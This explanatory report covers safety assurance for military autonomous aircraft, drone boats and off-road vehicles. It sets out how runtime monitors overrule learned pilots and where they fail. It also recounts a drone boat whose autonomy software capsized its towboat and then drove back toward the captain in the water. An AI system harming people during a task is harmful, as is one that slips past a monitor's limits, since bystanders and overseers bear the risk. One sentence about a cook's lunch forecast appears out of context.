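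In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force disclosed who won. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the safety pilots could disconnect the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights.

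If 1,200 miles per hour was the combined closing speed, the aircraft would have covered the last 2,000 feet in little more than a second. Even an excellent pilot takes a few tenths of a second to react, and the aircraft then needs time to turn. Safety at the closest point must therefore have depended largely on the agent's behaviour and on how the testers had arranged the pass.

The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The flights therefore tested many versions of the software. Their clean record is good evidence that the team could change software quickly and check it well enough to fly with a safety pilot. It is weaker evidence about any single version, and 21 flights are too few to reveal rare faults.

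No method existed for proving mathematically that the agents would obey their limits. The team instead trained and tested them to stay within the aircraft's performance envelope, avoid the ground and other aircraft, follow combat training rules and shoot only with a clear line of fire. An agent that has learned to obey a rule may still break it in a situation that nobody tried, so a test of this kind needs protection outside the agent as well. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* examines the hazards of a flight test in which a neural network, a program that learns from examples, controls one of two aircraft flying in formation. That 2022 analysis describes several outer layers of protection:

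- Crews fly only in clear weather, and between a minimum and a maximum altitude that keep the aircraft away from terrain.
- Engineers run every scenario in simulation before the flight.
- Automatic safety trips disconnect the network if the aircraft exceeds set limits.
- A safety pilot watches throughout and can take control.

These restrictions make a test safer but narrow the operating conditions it covers. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A's tests did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The F-16 pilot in the mock dogfights followed safety rules that an enemy would ignore.

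Researchers have since used the X-62A for other work, including tests in September 2024 of a system that overrides a pilot's unsafe commands. DARPA has moved its work on AI pilots to ordinary F-16s, which DARPA and the Air Force are converting under the VENOM programme. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown one of these F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot in the cockpit can use a switch to change between human and AI control. The next tests will involve several agents and combat beyond visual range.

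### Run-time assurance, step by step

Run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor can overrule a complex controller, already protects human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student F-16 pilot passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to pull out. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

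The same arrangement works with a neural network in the pilot's place:

1. The complex controller sends a command, such as a steep turn towards an opponent.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and predicts its path if the backup manoeuvre began now.
3. The switching rule compares that path with the terrain. If the aircraft would clear the ground with margin to spare, the controller's command goes through unchanged. If the margin has almost gone, the backup takes over.
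4. The backup flies a manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance. On the F-16, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
5. Once the path is clear, the controller gets control back.

The monitor has to look ahead because an aircraft can be unable to avoid a crash even though it has not yet broken any limit. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer stop in time.

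An automatic recovery system can also act too early. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Engineers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Needless recoveries could still make a drone lose a fight, even though it has no pilot to turn the system off.

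### The height needed to recover from a dive

Suppose an aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 700 feet per second (about 480 miles per hour) needs two seconds to roll level and build up the pull out of the dive. It loses about 990 feet in that time.

The height lost in the pull-out itself follows from the equations of motion in Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. If speed and pull stay constant, it is

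(*V*²/*g*) × ln((*N* − cos γ)/(*N* − 1))

where *V* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (32.2 feet per second squared), γ is the dive angle and *N* is the pull in multiples of gravity. At 5 g the aircraft loses another 1,080 feet, so it must start to recover at least 2,070 feet above the ground. Under the 1.5-second rule, a recovery that starts above about 2,810 feet would count as a nuisance. The monitor should therefore act between those two heights. At twice the speed, the pull-out would take four times the height.

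The height needed to recover also depends heavily on how hard the aircraft can pull. If a heavy load limits it to 3 g, the pull-out takes about 2,080 feet and the whole recovery about 3,070. A monitor still set for 5 g would start the recovery at 2,810 feet or lower, and the aircraft would hit the ground even though the monitor had followed its rule.

Singletary and colleagues had a much milder version of this problem when they flew their own monitor on the X-62A. The monitor gradually blends the backup's commands with the pilot's instead of switching abruptly. The backup's share of control is *e* to the power −β*h*, where *h* is the remaining safety margin and β sets how sharply that share rises as the margin shrinks. The pilot has almost complete control when the margin is large and none when it reaches zero.

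In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot tried to break the limits, which included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map and a maximum of 4 g. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the boundary but exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g, because the monitor's model of how the controls respond was too simple. The aircraft also bounced gently when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

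A pilot deliberately trying to exceed the aircraft's limits is a demanding test of a monitor, but a neural network might send patterns of commands that no pilot would. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related monitor with a neural network in control, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The monitor kept the simulated aircraft within its limits.

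### What the monitor cannot catch

A monitor can enforce only limits that engineers have written down and that the aircraft's sensors can measure. A learned pilot may chase the wrong aircraft, abandon the fighter it should protect or burn the fuel it needs for the flight home while keeping its turns and height within those limits, and the monitor will then let every command through.

Engineers can write limits that rule out some of these mistakes. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes checking whether a high-level command would still leave a vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A similar check could reject an attack that would leave a drone too little fuel to return. It could not establish whether the aircraft on the radar was hostile, because no formula defines "hostile" in terms of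 position and speed. Evidence about that judgment has to come from tests of the sensors, the identification software and the people who approve an attack.

The monitor also needs working sensors. If the instrument that tracks the aircraft's attitude fails, an automatic recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The F-16's system therefore switches itself off when a part it depends on has failed, and it does not act during landings, aerial refuelling or flight at very low speeds. A human pilot covers those gaps, but a drone needs another safeguard, which its assurance case should identify.

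### Airworthiness approval for learned software

An airworthiness authority decides whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly. In civil aviation, a failure counts as extremely improbable only if it occurs no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Test flights cannot show that a failure is that rare, so authorities rely heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and checked the software. Learned software provides less of this evidence because its requirements are hard to trace. Kohler writes that flight programmes historically prohibited machine learning because of its high risk and the lack of independent control.

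Run-time assurance could make approval more practical. The authority would examine the monitor, the switch, the backup manoeuvre and the sensors they use, all of which are simpler than the learned controller. Engineers could then retrain the controller without repeating the safety verification. Hobbs and colleagues call this a near-term path to certification, but warn that it still requires some confidence in the controller.

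A rough calculation supports the warning. Hobbs and colleagues put the reliability of the F-16's ground-avoidance system at 98 per cent. Suppose this means that it fails in one emergency out of 50. If a human pilot needs rescuing once in 100,000 flight hours, the aircraft will hit the ground about once in five million hours. If a learned pilot with the same monitor needs rescuing every ten hours, the aircraft will hit the ground about once in 500 hours. An authority should therefore ask how often the monitor intervened in tests, and ask again after each retraining, because a new version may score better in combat by flying closer to the limits.

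The X-62A is a test aircraft, and it flew over a test range with a person on board who could disconnect the software. Its flights therefore do not show what an authority should accept for routine service.

### The crash of the YFQ-42A

General Atomics built the YFQ-42A for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing semi-autonomous drones that fly alongside crewed fighters and take directions from their pilots. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. On 6 April 2026, one crashed shortly after take-off at the company's airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss.

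The company and the Air Force reviewed the accident together and traced it to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). David Alexander, the president of the company's aircraft business, told Trimble in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the company's standard autopilot has flown almost 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million hours, but on long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed a new autopilot that could make sharp turns without overstressing the aircraft. Alexander said the new autopilot had only about 43 flights, and that the company had found and fixed the fault.

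The new autopilot uses a technique called nonlinear inversion. It starts with the motion the aircraft should make and works backwards, using a mathematical model of the aircraft, to the control-surface positions that would produce it. The model must have the right weight, because the same lift accelerates a heavy aircraft less than a light one. It must also have the right centre of gravity, the point at which the aircraft would balance, because this affects how strongly the controls raise or lower the nose. Wrong values can make the autopilot move the controls too much or too little, and shortly after take-off the aircraft has very little height in which to recover.

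General Atomics changed the software, and unnamed "technical authorities" endorsed the changes after what the company called a stringent evaluation. The drone flew again on 20 May, the day before the company announced its return, according to Defense One (2026). The company's public account does not explain how the wrong values arose. If someone entered the wrong load before the flight, a second check on the ground might prevent a repeat. If the autopilot miscalculated the values from good data, engineers would have to correct the calculation and test it with many combinations of fuel and weapons. The software fix suggests a miscalculation, but the software could also have failed to reject a bad entry.

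Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. The crash shows only that testing found this fault. Finding it over an empty desert is better than finding it in a squadron, but a cheaper test might have found it first. For example, engineers could give the autopilot wrong weights in a simulator, or have software compare the aircraft's acceleration on the runway with the acceleration expected for its supposed weight, and stop the take-off if the two don't match.

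### Was learned software involved?

Machine learning probably played no part in the crash. Nonlinear inversion is a conventional engineering technique, and neither Alexander nor the company mentioned machine learning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* adds that the autopilot is separate from the mission software, which it calls the "AI pilot". The public evidence is weaker than a published accident report because it comes mainly from the manufacturer and the Air Force, which both want the programme to succeed. It is consistent, though, and none of it points to the AI.

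The X-62A's agents flew an aircraft type with decades of service, and a person could take over, whereas the YFQ-42A was a new aircraft with a new autopilot and nobody on board. The two cases therefore don't show that learned pilots are safer than conventional autopilots.

The crash shows that assurance effort should depend on what a component can do to the aircraft, whether or not it contains AI. A review that examined only the learned parts of the YFQ-42A would have missed the autopilot. The older autopilot's 9.3 million hours are little evidence that the YFQ-42A's is safe, because they were flown with different software in gentler conditions. On a drone that relies on run-time assurance, the flight software needs especially close review because it is likely to fly the backup manoeuvre. If it has the wrong figure for the aircraft's weight, it may fly that manoeuvre wrongly too.

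### Separating flight software from mission software

The programme's first two designs, the YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, divide the work between two kinds of software. Flight software keeps the aircraft stable and within its limits. Mission software uses a person's basic directions to determine where to go and how to manoeuvre, then sends commands to the flight software. Collins Aerospace supplies the mission software for the YFQ-42A and Shield AI for the YFQ-44A, according to DefenseScoop's *General Atomics*. The Collins software connects to the aircraft through A-GRA, a government standard for such connections, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*.

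The separation lets developers update the mission software faster. If engineers have shown that the flight software will keep the aircraft safe whatever command it receives, a new version of the mission software could change its tactics every week without a new review of the flight controls. The Air Force could also replace one supplier's mission software with another's. In 2025, after one of its older drones, an MQ-20, carried out a simulated shoot-down in a test, General Atomics argued that aircraft hardware should work with software from any source because mission software is changing so fast (AviationPros, *Newest GS-ASI Autonomous Jet Demo Includes Successful Simulated Shoot-Down*, 2025). The VENOM kit similarly adds AI control to an F-16 without changing the jet's core software.

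The argument depends on that opening assumption about the flight software. The software must reject or soften any unsafe command, including sequences that look harmless one at a time, such as hard turns left and right in rapid alternation. Its limits must also match the aircraft's current condition. Fuel burns off during a flight, and firing a missile removes roughly 350 pounds at once, so the safe limits at landing may differ from those at take-off. The April crash was a failure of this kind in the flight software.

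A fault in the mission software must also have no other way to affect the flight controls. If both programs run on one computer, the mission software could use up the processing time that the flight software needs. If both rely on the same false satellite position, the mission software may steer the aircraft into forbidden airspace while the flight software calculates that it is still outside. The head cook's check on the lunch forecast had the same weakness.

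The two suppliers also have to agree on what each command means. An order to descend to 3,000 feet over a 2,500-foot plateau is safe if it means height above the ground, but it leaves only 500 feet of clearance if it means height above sea level. If the mission software stops sending commands, the flight software needs a safe default, such as circling in a clear area or returning to base.

Testers can check most of these conditions on the ground by feeding the flight software millions of random, contradictory and missing commands. That would support faster updates as far as flight safety is concerned, but each new version of the mission software still needs its decisions tested, because the flight software will carry out a turn that is safe to fly even if it is towards the wrong target.

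### Crewed fighters and live missiles

The programme has moved quickly since the crash. In June both manufacturers received production contracts, and the Air Force aims to field at least 150 aircraft from this first batch (DefenseScoop, 2026). As of September, the Air Force planned to have 500 drone fighters in service by 2032. The production versions of the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A are called the FQ-42A Vengeance and the FQ-44A Fury. A third design, Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A, had made its first fully autonomous flight by early October (Stassis, 2026).

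In May, a week after the YFQ-42A returned to the air, General Atomics announced a test that paired a crewed F-35 with an MQ-20 standing in for the new drone. *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that by 21 September the FQ-42A itself was flying with crewed Air Force fighters, although full teaming trials were still to come. Unlike a crash in empty desert, which destroys only the aircraft, a wrong turn in formation could kill a pilot who has only seconds to avoid it.

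Weapons tests began with inert missiles, which let engineers check how the drones handled with the extra load. In July a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December that the YFQ-42A had become the first of these drones to fire an AIM-120 from an internal weapons bay. Both shots were at digital targets, so they tested the release, the data link and the aircraft's handling, but not whether the system could identify a real aircraft. An Australian MQ-28 drone had already hit a real target drone with an AIM-120 in December 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

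The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a person can decide to release one. Once a human operator has authorised a shot, the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence by itself within limits the pilot has set. The requirement for human authorisation is the programme's own rule and not a general American one.

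Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, argued in December 2023 that people could supervise AI in air combat but would lose if they tried to intervene, because software reacts much faster. The argument is strongest for a close dogfight like the X-62A's. The AIM-120 can hit aircraft far beyond visual range, where an operator will often have more time to decide, so the rule should be less of a disadvantage there.

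The operator can make a wrong decision if the information behind it is wrong, as with the targets that Maven proposes. The decision can also go out of date while the aircraft is preparing to fire. Testers could measure both problems with digital targets. They could give operators some false identifications and count how many the operators approve. They could also move a friendly aircraft next to the target just after the operator approves the shot, and count how often the drone still fires.

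## Vessels: three accidents with American drone boats

A boat in trouble can usually stop its engine and drift, so it has an easier fallback than an aircraft. But small American drone boats had three notable accidents in less than a year. In August 2024 one cut a rowing boat in half in Baltimore. In June 2025 another capsized the boat that was towing it out of a Californian harbour, and a month later a third ran over another drone boat that had stopped. All three accidents happened during tests, and in at least two the test arrangements created much of the danger.

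### A test with the collision avoidance switched off

On 7 August 2024, a 16-foot autonomous boat called VICAR 602 hit a 27-foot scull, a narrow racing boat, on the Patapsco River. VICAR 602 belonged to Maritime Applied Physics Corporation, now called BlackSea Technologies, and was undergoing a 72-hour test. According to Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*, the rower, a member of a local rowing club, jumped into the river moments before the collision, which destroyed the scull.

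The Coast Guard's investigation found that the test required the boat's collision avoidance to be off, so people on a crewed boat nearby had to watch for traffic. The company had cut this watch from three people to two, and both were distracted. The test also took place away from any agreed site.

A rower at 6 to 7 knots covers about 560 to 650 metres in three minutes, so the scull was probably more than half a kilometre from the point of impact three minutes before VICAR 602 hit it. Someone who looked round once a minute would have had two or three chances to see it coming, but someone who saw an empty river and then worked on something else for three minutes could have missed the whole approach.

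A third watcher might have helped, depending on what distracted the other two. Suppose each watcher looks away a fifth of the time, independently of the others. Then nobody is looking 4 per cent of the time with two watchers, and 0.8 per cent with three. But if the same events distract everyone, such as alarms on the test equipment, nobody is looking 20 per cent of the time, however many watchers there are. Giving one person only the job of keeping watch would help more than adding a third watcher.

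Developers usually write an assurance case for the finished product. VICAR 602 differed from that product on that day because it had no collision avoidance and depended on two people in another boat, so it needed its own assurance case. The main claim would be that the watchers will see any approaching vessel and stop the drone in time. Testers could gather evidence by having a colleague drive a small boat towards the drone at unannounced times and measuring how long the watchers take to react. The case should also list its assumptions, such as three watchers and a site with little traffic, and require the test to stop when any assumption no longer holds.

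### What it means to follow the collision rules

Leaving the collision avoidance on might not have saved the scull. The boat's maker told the Coast Guard that it could follow rules 13 to 17 of the international collision regulations, but offered no standard for validating that claim. The lack of a standard is the report's most important finding for assurance. While a company can easily restore a third watcher, it is harder to prove that a boat avoids collisions when nobody has defined what counts as proof.

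The five rules cover vessels that are in danger of hitting each other:

- **Rule 13.** A vessel that overtakes another must keep out of its way. Practical Sailor explains that this includes approaching from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other vessel's beam, the line straight out from its side.
- **Rule 14.** When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right), so that they pass port side to port side.
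- **Rule 15.** When two power-driven vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side gives way.
- **Rule 16.** A vessel that has to give way must act early and make a substantial change.
- **Rule 17.** The other vessel keeps its course and speed. It may act if the first one is failing to give way, and must act once the first can no longer prevent a collision alone.

Rules 14 and 15 apply only between power-driven vessels, and a scull is rowed. Another rule gives sailing and fishing boats priority over motorboats but doesn't mention rowing boats. Unless VICAR 602 was overtaking, none of the five rules settled who should give way. Sail Delmarva's *Human Powered* (2021) quotes the Coast Guard's answer for kayaks and canoes, which the Coast Guard also treats as vessels under oars. It says that who gives way depends on Rule 2 and on the notion that such boats are less able than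 most others.

A drone boat could follow rules 13 to 17 perfectly and still run down a rower. Rule 2 of the navigation rules published by NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, also requires crews to take any precaution called for by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by special circumstances. For a motorboat that meets a rower, good seamanship means slowing down and keeping well clear, partly because its wake could swamp the scull.

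Good seamanship is hard to test because the rules describe it without numbers. They don't say how many seconds count as "early" or how many degrees count as "substantial". Rule 2 also requires a vessel to depart from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger, so a test that marks every departure as a failure would sometimes penalise the right decision.

The number of possible encounters also makes testing difficult. Testers need 720 runs to cover encounters with one other vessel if they vary its direction (12 options), speed (five) and type (four), along with visibility (three levels). With two other vessels at once, there are nearly 87,000 combinations. Simulation can cover that many, but it must reproduce how faintly a low, narrow scull shows up on radar.

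Companies have offered simpler evidence. L3Harris (2022), a defence contractor, announced that the Navy transport ship USNS Apalachicola had completed more than 120 hours of autonomous navigation in line with the collision rules, and had manoeuvred through set scenarios. Even if the ship broke no rule in 120 hours, its true violation rate could be as high as one every 40 hours, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Hours are also a poor measure, because a ship can sail for days on an empty sea without having to give way. Set scenarios are better evidence, provided they include awkward cases such as rowers.

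A usable standard would probably combine measurements with judgement. Testers could require a minimum passing distance for each type of vessel, a latest time for the first turn, and a maximum speed near small boats. They could then show experienced mariners recordings of encounters in which either software or a person was steering, and ask them to mark poor seamanship without knowing which it was. The mariners would sometimes disagree, which would show where the rules leave room for choice.

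### A boat on a tow line, told to keep 80 metres from everything

The June 2025 accident happened during a test, while the drone was supposed to be inactive. The test was part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of drones quickly, and was meant to compare autonomy software from L3Harris and Anduril. Both companies' software ran on the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC, a 16-foot drone boat that BlackSea builds. Katrina Manson describes the accident in the book *Project Maven*, in an extract published by Isegoria (2026).

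On 23 June, support boats were towing the drones out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. Their engines were in neutral and their autonomy was off, because nobody was supposed to enable it until the drones were well out to sea. An operator on the dock then mistakenly sent one drone a message that released the safety lock keeping it out of autonomous mode. Its L3Harris software required it to stay 80 metres from all other objects.

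The drone sped away while still tied to the towboat, then swung from side to side in front of it. The towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The drone turned back and advanced quickly towards the overturned boat. Another towboat moved between the drone and the captain in the water, and a third boat pulled the captain out. All this took about three minutes.

Both of the rules that combined here are sensible on their own. Keeping 80 metres from every object prevents collisions in open water, and towing drones out of harbour with their autonomy off keeps untested software away from crowded docks. But a harbour tow line is usually far shorter than 80 metres, so a drone whose autonomy switches on under tow is already breaking its distance rule and cannot comply while the line holds it. The software keeps driving the drone away from the towboat, and the taut line can then drag the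 towboat sideways and roll it over, a familiar danger in towing.

Testing each rule separately would not have revealed the conflict, because the distance rule would have passed in open water and the towing procedure would have passed with the autonomy off. To find it, someone had to ask what would happen if the drone became autonomous while attached to something. Engineers can look for such conflicts systematically by listing the drone's modes and the physical situations it can be in, such as moored, under tow, aground or beside a fuel pump, and then considering every combination. Five modes and eight situations give only 40 combinations, which a few people could discuss in a day. For each dangerous combination, the assurance case should include what prevents it and how many mistakes would lead to it, which on the June tow was one.

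After the accident, engineers added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands and made each boat display its mode prominently. The button is a large improvement. Suppose operators send one wrong message in every 10,000, and 100 boats each receive ten messages a day. A wrong message will go out about every ten days. If the button stops 99 in 100 of them, one will get through about every three years. The other figures are invented, but a fleet of 100 is realistic, since BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs by August 2025.

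The button does not let a towboat's captain stop a drone that has started. The captain in June had no way to do so, despite being the person in most danger and the first to see what was happening. A wireless stop control on the towboat, or a line that the crew can release under load, would protect against sudden movement from any cause, including unforeseen ones.

Accounts of the cause differ. The Navy attributed the accident to an "inadvertent command" that turned on the engine. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that the Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. Manson writes that a safety investigation traced it to the operator on the dock. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. Jeans, a Reuters reporter, quotes an unnamed person with direct knowledge who blamed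 both California accidents on a mix of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software.

Manson's account of the trigger is the most specific and fits the Navy's statement. But the mistaken message does not explain why a boat told to keep its distance drove back towards the capsized towboat, and Manson says the reason remains unclear. The tow line may have pulled it round, or the software may have had a separate fault. Even with a button, an assurance case for the same software leaves this question open until someone finds the cause.

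### The drone that ran over another

In July 2025 the Navy was testing several drone boats together off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second boat hit its starboard side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from BlackSea and its rival Saronic. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) concludes from video obtained by Reuters that BlackSea's boat, a GARC, probably struck Saronic's, a Corsair. The GARC hit a wave just before the impact and appeared to continue on its course afterwards.

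Under the collision rules, a power-driven vessel must keep clear of one that cannot manoeuvre. Public accounts do not establish whether the moving boat's collision avoidance was on, whether its sensors detected the Corsair, or whether anyone tried to stop the moving boat. If collision avoidance was on and failed, the boat needs more tests against stationary objects. If it was off, as in Baltimore, the staff should have halted every other boat as soon as one stalled.

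The accident also shows that stopping is a safe fallback on an empty sea but not among fast boats, where a stalled boat is an obstacle. An assurance case for drones that operate together therefore has to cover what the others do when one fails. A simple test is to switch one boat off at random moments and measure how close the others come, first in simulation and then at low speed with plenty of room.

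### Software, controls and the conduct of the test

"Human error" and "software failure" are too broad to guide repairs. The table distinguishes between the autonomy software (which decides where the boat goes), the operator interface (which people use to command the boat and see its state), and the way people ran the test.

| Accident | Autonomy software | Operator interface | Conduct of the test |
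|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, August 2024 | Collision avoidance off, and no standard for validating it | No reported fault | Two distracted watchers instead of three; site not agreed |
| Channel Islands Harbor, June 2025 | Tried to keep 80 metres from objects while tied to one | One mistaken message released the safety lock; mode not prominent | Towboat captain had no means of stopping the drone |
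| Off California, July 2025 | One boat stalled; why the other failed to avoid it is unclear | Unclear | A boat was still moving fast near the stalled one |

The evidence is strongest for Baltimore, where the Coast Guard investigated and published its findings. The evidence for the California accidents comes mostly from journalists and unnamed sources. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment to Reuters. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris after the July collision, according to Jeans. The pause suggests concern about the software, but a buyer may pause a contract before it knows who was at fault. L3Harris says it stands behind the product's safety.

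Better navigation software alone would not have prevented the Baltimore or June accidents. In Baltimore the software was not allowed to avoid collisions, and in June it was not supposed to be running. More sea trials of the software in its normal state would not have covered the conditions in which either accident happened. The tests themselves created these hazards, and programmes that test more often to improve safety will face them more often unless they assess the test as carefully as the boat.

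### What the Coast Guard can require

On 27 January 2026, almost 18 months after the Baltimore collision, the Coast Guard published findings of concern on the safe operation of autonomous vessels. Its *Findings of Concern* page describes such notices as similar to safety alerts, but without the urgency. They share lessons and create no new legal duties. Both California accidents happened between the collision and the notice, and both involved boats built by the company that had owned VICAR 602. An earlier notice might not have prevented them, because the immediate causes were different, but the warning that a trial may remove a boat's normal safeguards could have helped testers.

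The Coast Guard's local commanders, called Captains of the Port, can restrict or stop an operation and close an area to other traffic. They judge requests to test autonomous vessels case by case and had received 48 since 2024, according to *Coast Guard Approaches to Autonomous Ship Regulation* (Von Ah, 2025), the Government Accountability Office's testimony to Congress. Companies have complained that decisions vary between ports. Coast Guard officials said they had not yet evaluated enough examples of the technology, partly because companies may be unwilling to share proprietary design standards. Without that information, it is harder to develop the kind of standard that was missing in Baltimore.

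In June, the U.S. Coast Guard issued new guidance. *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026) acknowledges that no specific regulations address autonomous technology on uninspected vessels, the category that normally includes small test boats. It encourages operators to tell the Captain of the Port in advance where and when they will run, how people will supervise the boat, and what happens if communications fail. A notice reported in Maritime Professional's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* strongly recommends the same early contact. An operator who does not make contact breaks no rule in the guidance, but the Captain of the Port may then order the boat to stop.

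The Coast Guard also wants a statement of how the boat and its operator will comply with the collision rules, especially on lookout, manoeuvring, navigation and lights. This is useful because it makes a company put its claim in writing. But the guidance sets no test that the boat must pass, so a company could answer much as VICAR 602's maker did, by naming the rules its boat follows. Captains of the Port could ask for more, such as a list of the encounters the company has tested, including any with rowing boats, and how close the boat came to the other vessel in each.

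The guidance excludes public vessels, which the government owns, or charters and operates itself, for non-commercial purposes. Two identical drone boats on the same river can therefore be treated differently if the Navy has bought only one of them. The guidance also excludes NOAA's small research drones, although the Coast Guard can still act on an immediate safety concern. On 10 August 2024, three days after the Baltimore collision, a drone identified as a NOAA vessel collided with a 45-foot pleasure boat near Monroe, Michigan. Rescuers towed the two ashore still stuck together, according to NOAA (2024).

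### The international code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets shipping standards, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory. It is meant to make autonomous ships as safe as conventional ones, and it requires every ship to have a human master, who is responsible for the ship but need not be on board.

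Several of the code's provisions address the mistakes in these accidents. A ship that starts operating while still under test should have extra layers of protection and a provisional certificate that limits the area and period of the test. If the assumptions behind its approval change, the operator should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The code gives the example of a control centre approved for one ship that adds a second. Cutting a watch from three people to two would be a similar change.

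Under the code's provisions for remote control, only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, and displays on board and ashore should show which one. People should be able to override the navigation system simply and immediately, by means that do not depend on it. These provisions would have made the June accident less likely. But the override only has to work from places where someone can control the ship's navigation, which would not normally include a towboat. The chapter on towing directs remote operators to consider other people involved, but does not require giving those people a way to stop the ship.

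The code does not settle how to prove good seamanship either. It requires that autonomous ships should be able to follow the collision rules, and that their manoeuvres should be timely and based on an assessment of the risk, but it gives no distances, times or pass marks. The applicant for approval agrees the criteria with the national authority, so the code, like the framework of Kapusta and colleagues, leaves open how much evidence is enough.

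The IMO code does not bind the boats in the three accidents. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, which are far larger than a 16-foot drone boat, although the IMO has invited governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable. It also expressly excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. The code is voluntary, but the IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, after governments have gained experience with the voluntary one, and to bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

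Naval vessels still have to follow the collision rules, which apply to all vessels on the high seas. No outside body checks whether their software can follow these rules, so navies have to organise that check themselves. Britain's defence regulator has a guide for this, the Ministry of Defence's *DSA03 DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems*, which covers warships.

According to Manson, Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel in the summer of 2025. Breaking Defense reported that in July 2026 American forces used an uncrewed vessel to strike a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran, the first time the United States had used such vessels in combat. If one mistaken message can release the safety lock on an armed boat, it would endanger many more people than just the captain of a towboat.

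## Ground vehicles: the off-road trials of DARPA's RACER programme

A drone boat mainly has to avoid objects that stick up out of the water. An off-road vehicle also has to judge the ground, because it can roll over on a slope or drop into a ditch. DARPA worked on this problem from 2021 to early 2026 in its Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER) programme. The RACER software drove empty vehicles across hundreds of miles of desert and scrub. This distance shows that the software can drive off road, but it is far too short to show that serious failures are rare.

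### Why open ground is difficult

A self-driving car can rely on lanes, traffic rules and detailed maps. DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020), a call for research on simulators, explains that off-road vehicles have no road network or driving rules and only limited maps. Soil and plants give way under them, and obstacles come in hundreds of types. Vehicles running earlier military software averaged no more than 2.5 metres per second (5.6 miles per hour) in such terrain.

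Stuart Young, who managed RACER, explains in AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles* that even the best maps DARPA could get lacked the necessary detail. In a war, wrecks may also block a route that was clear when someone mapped it.

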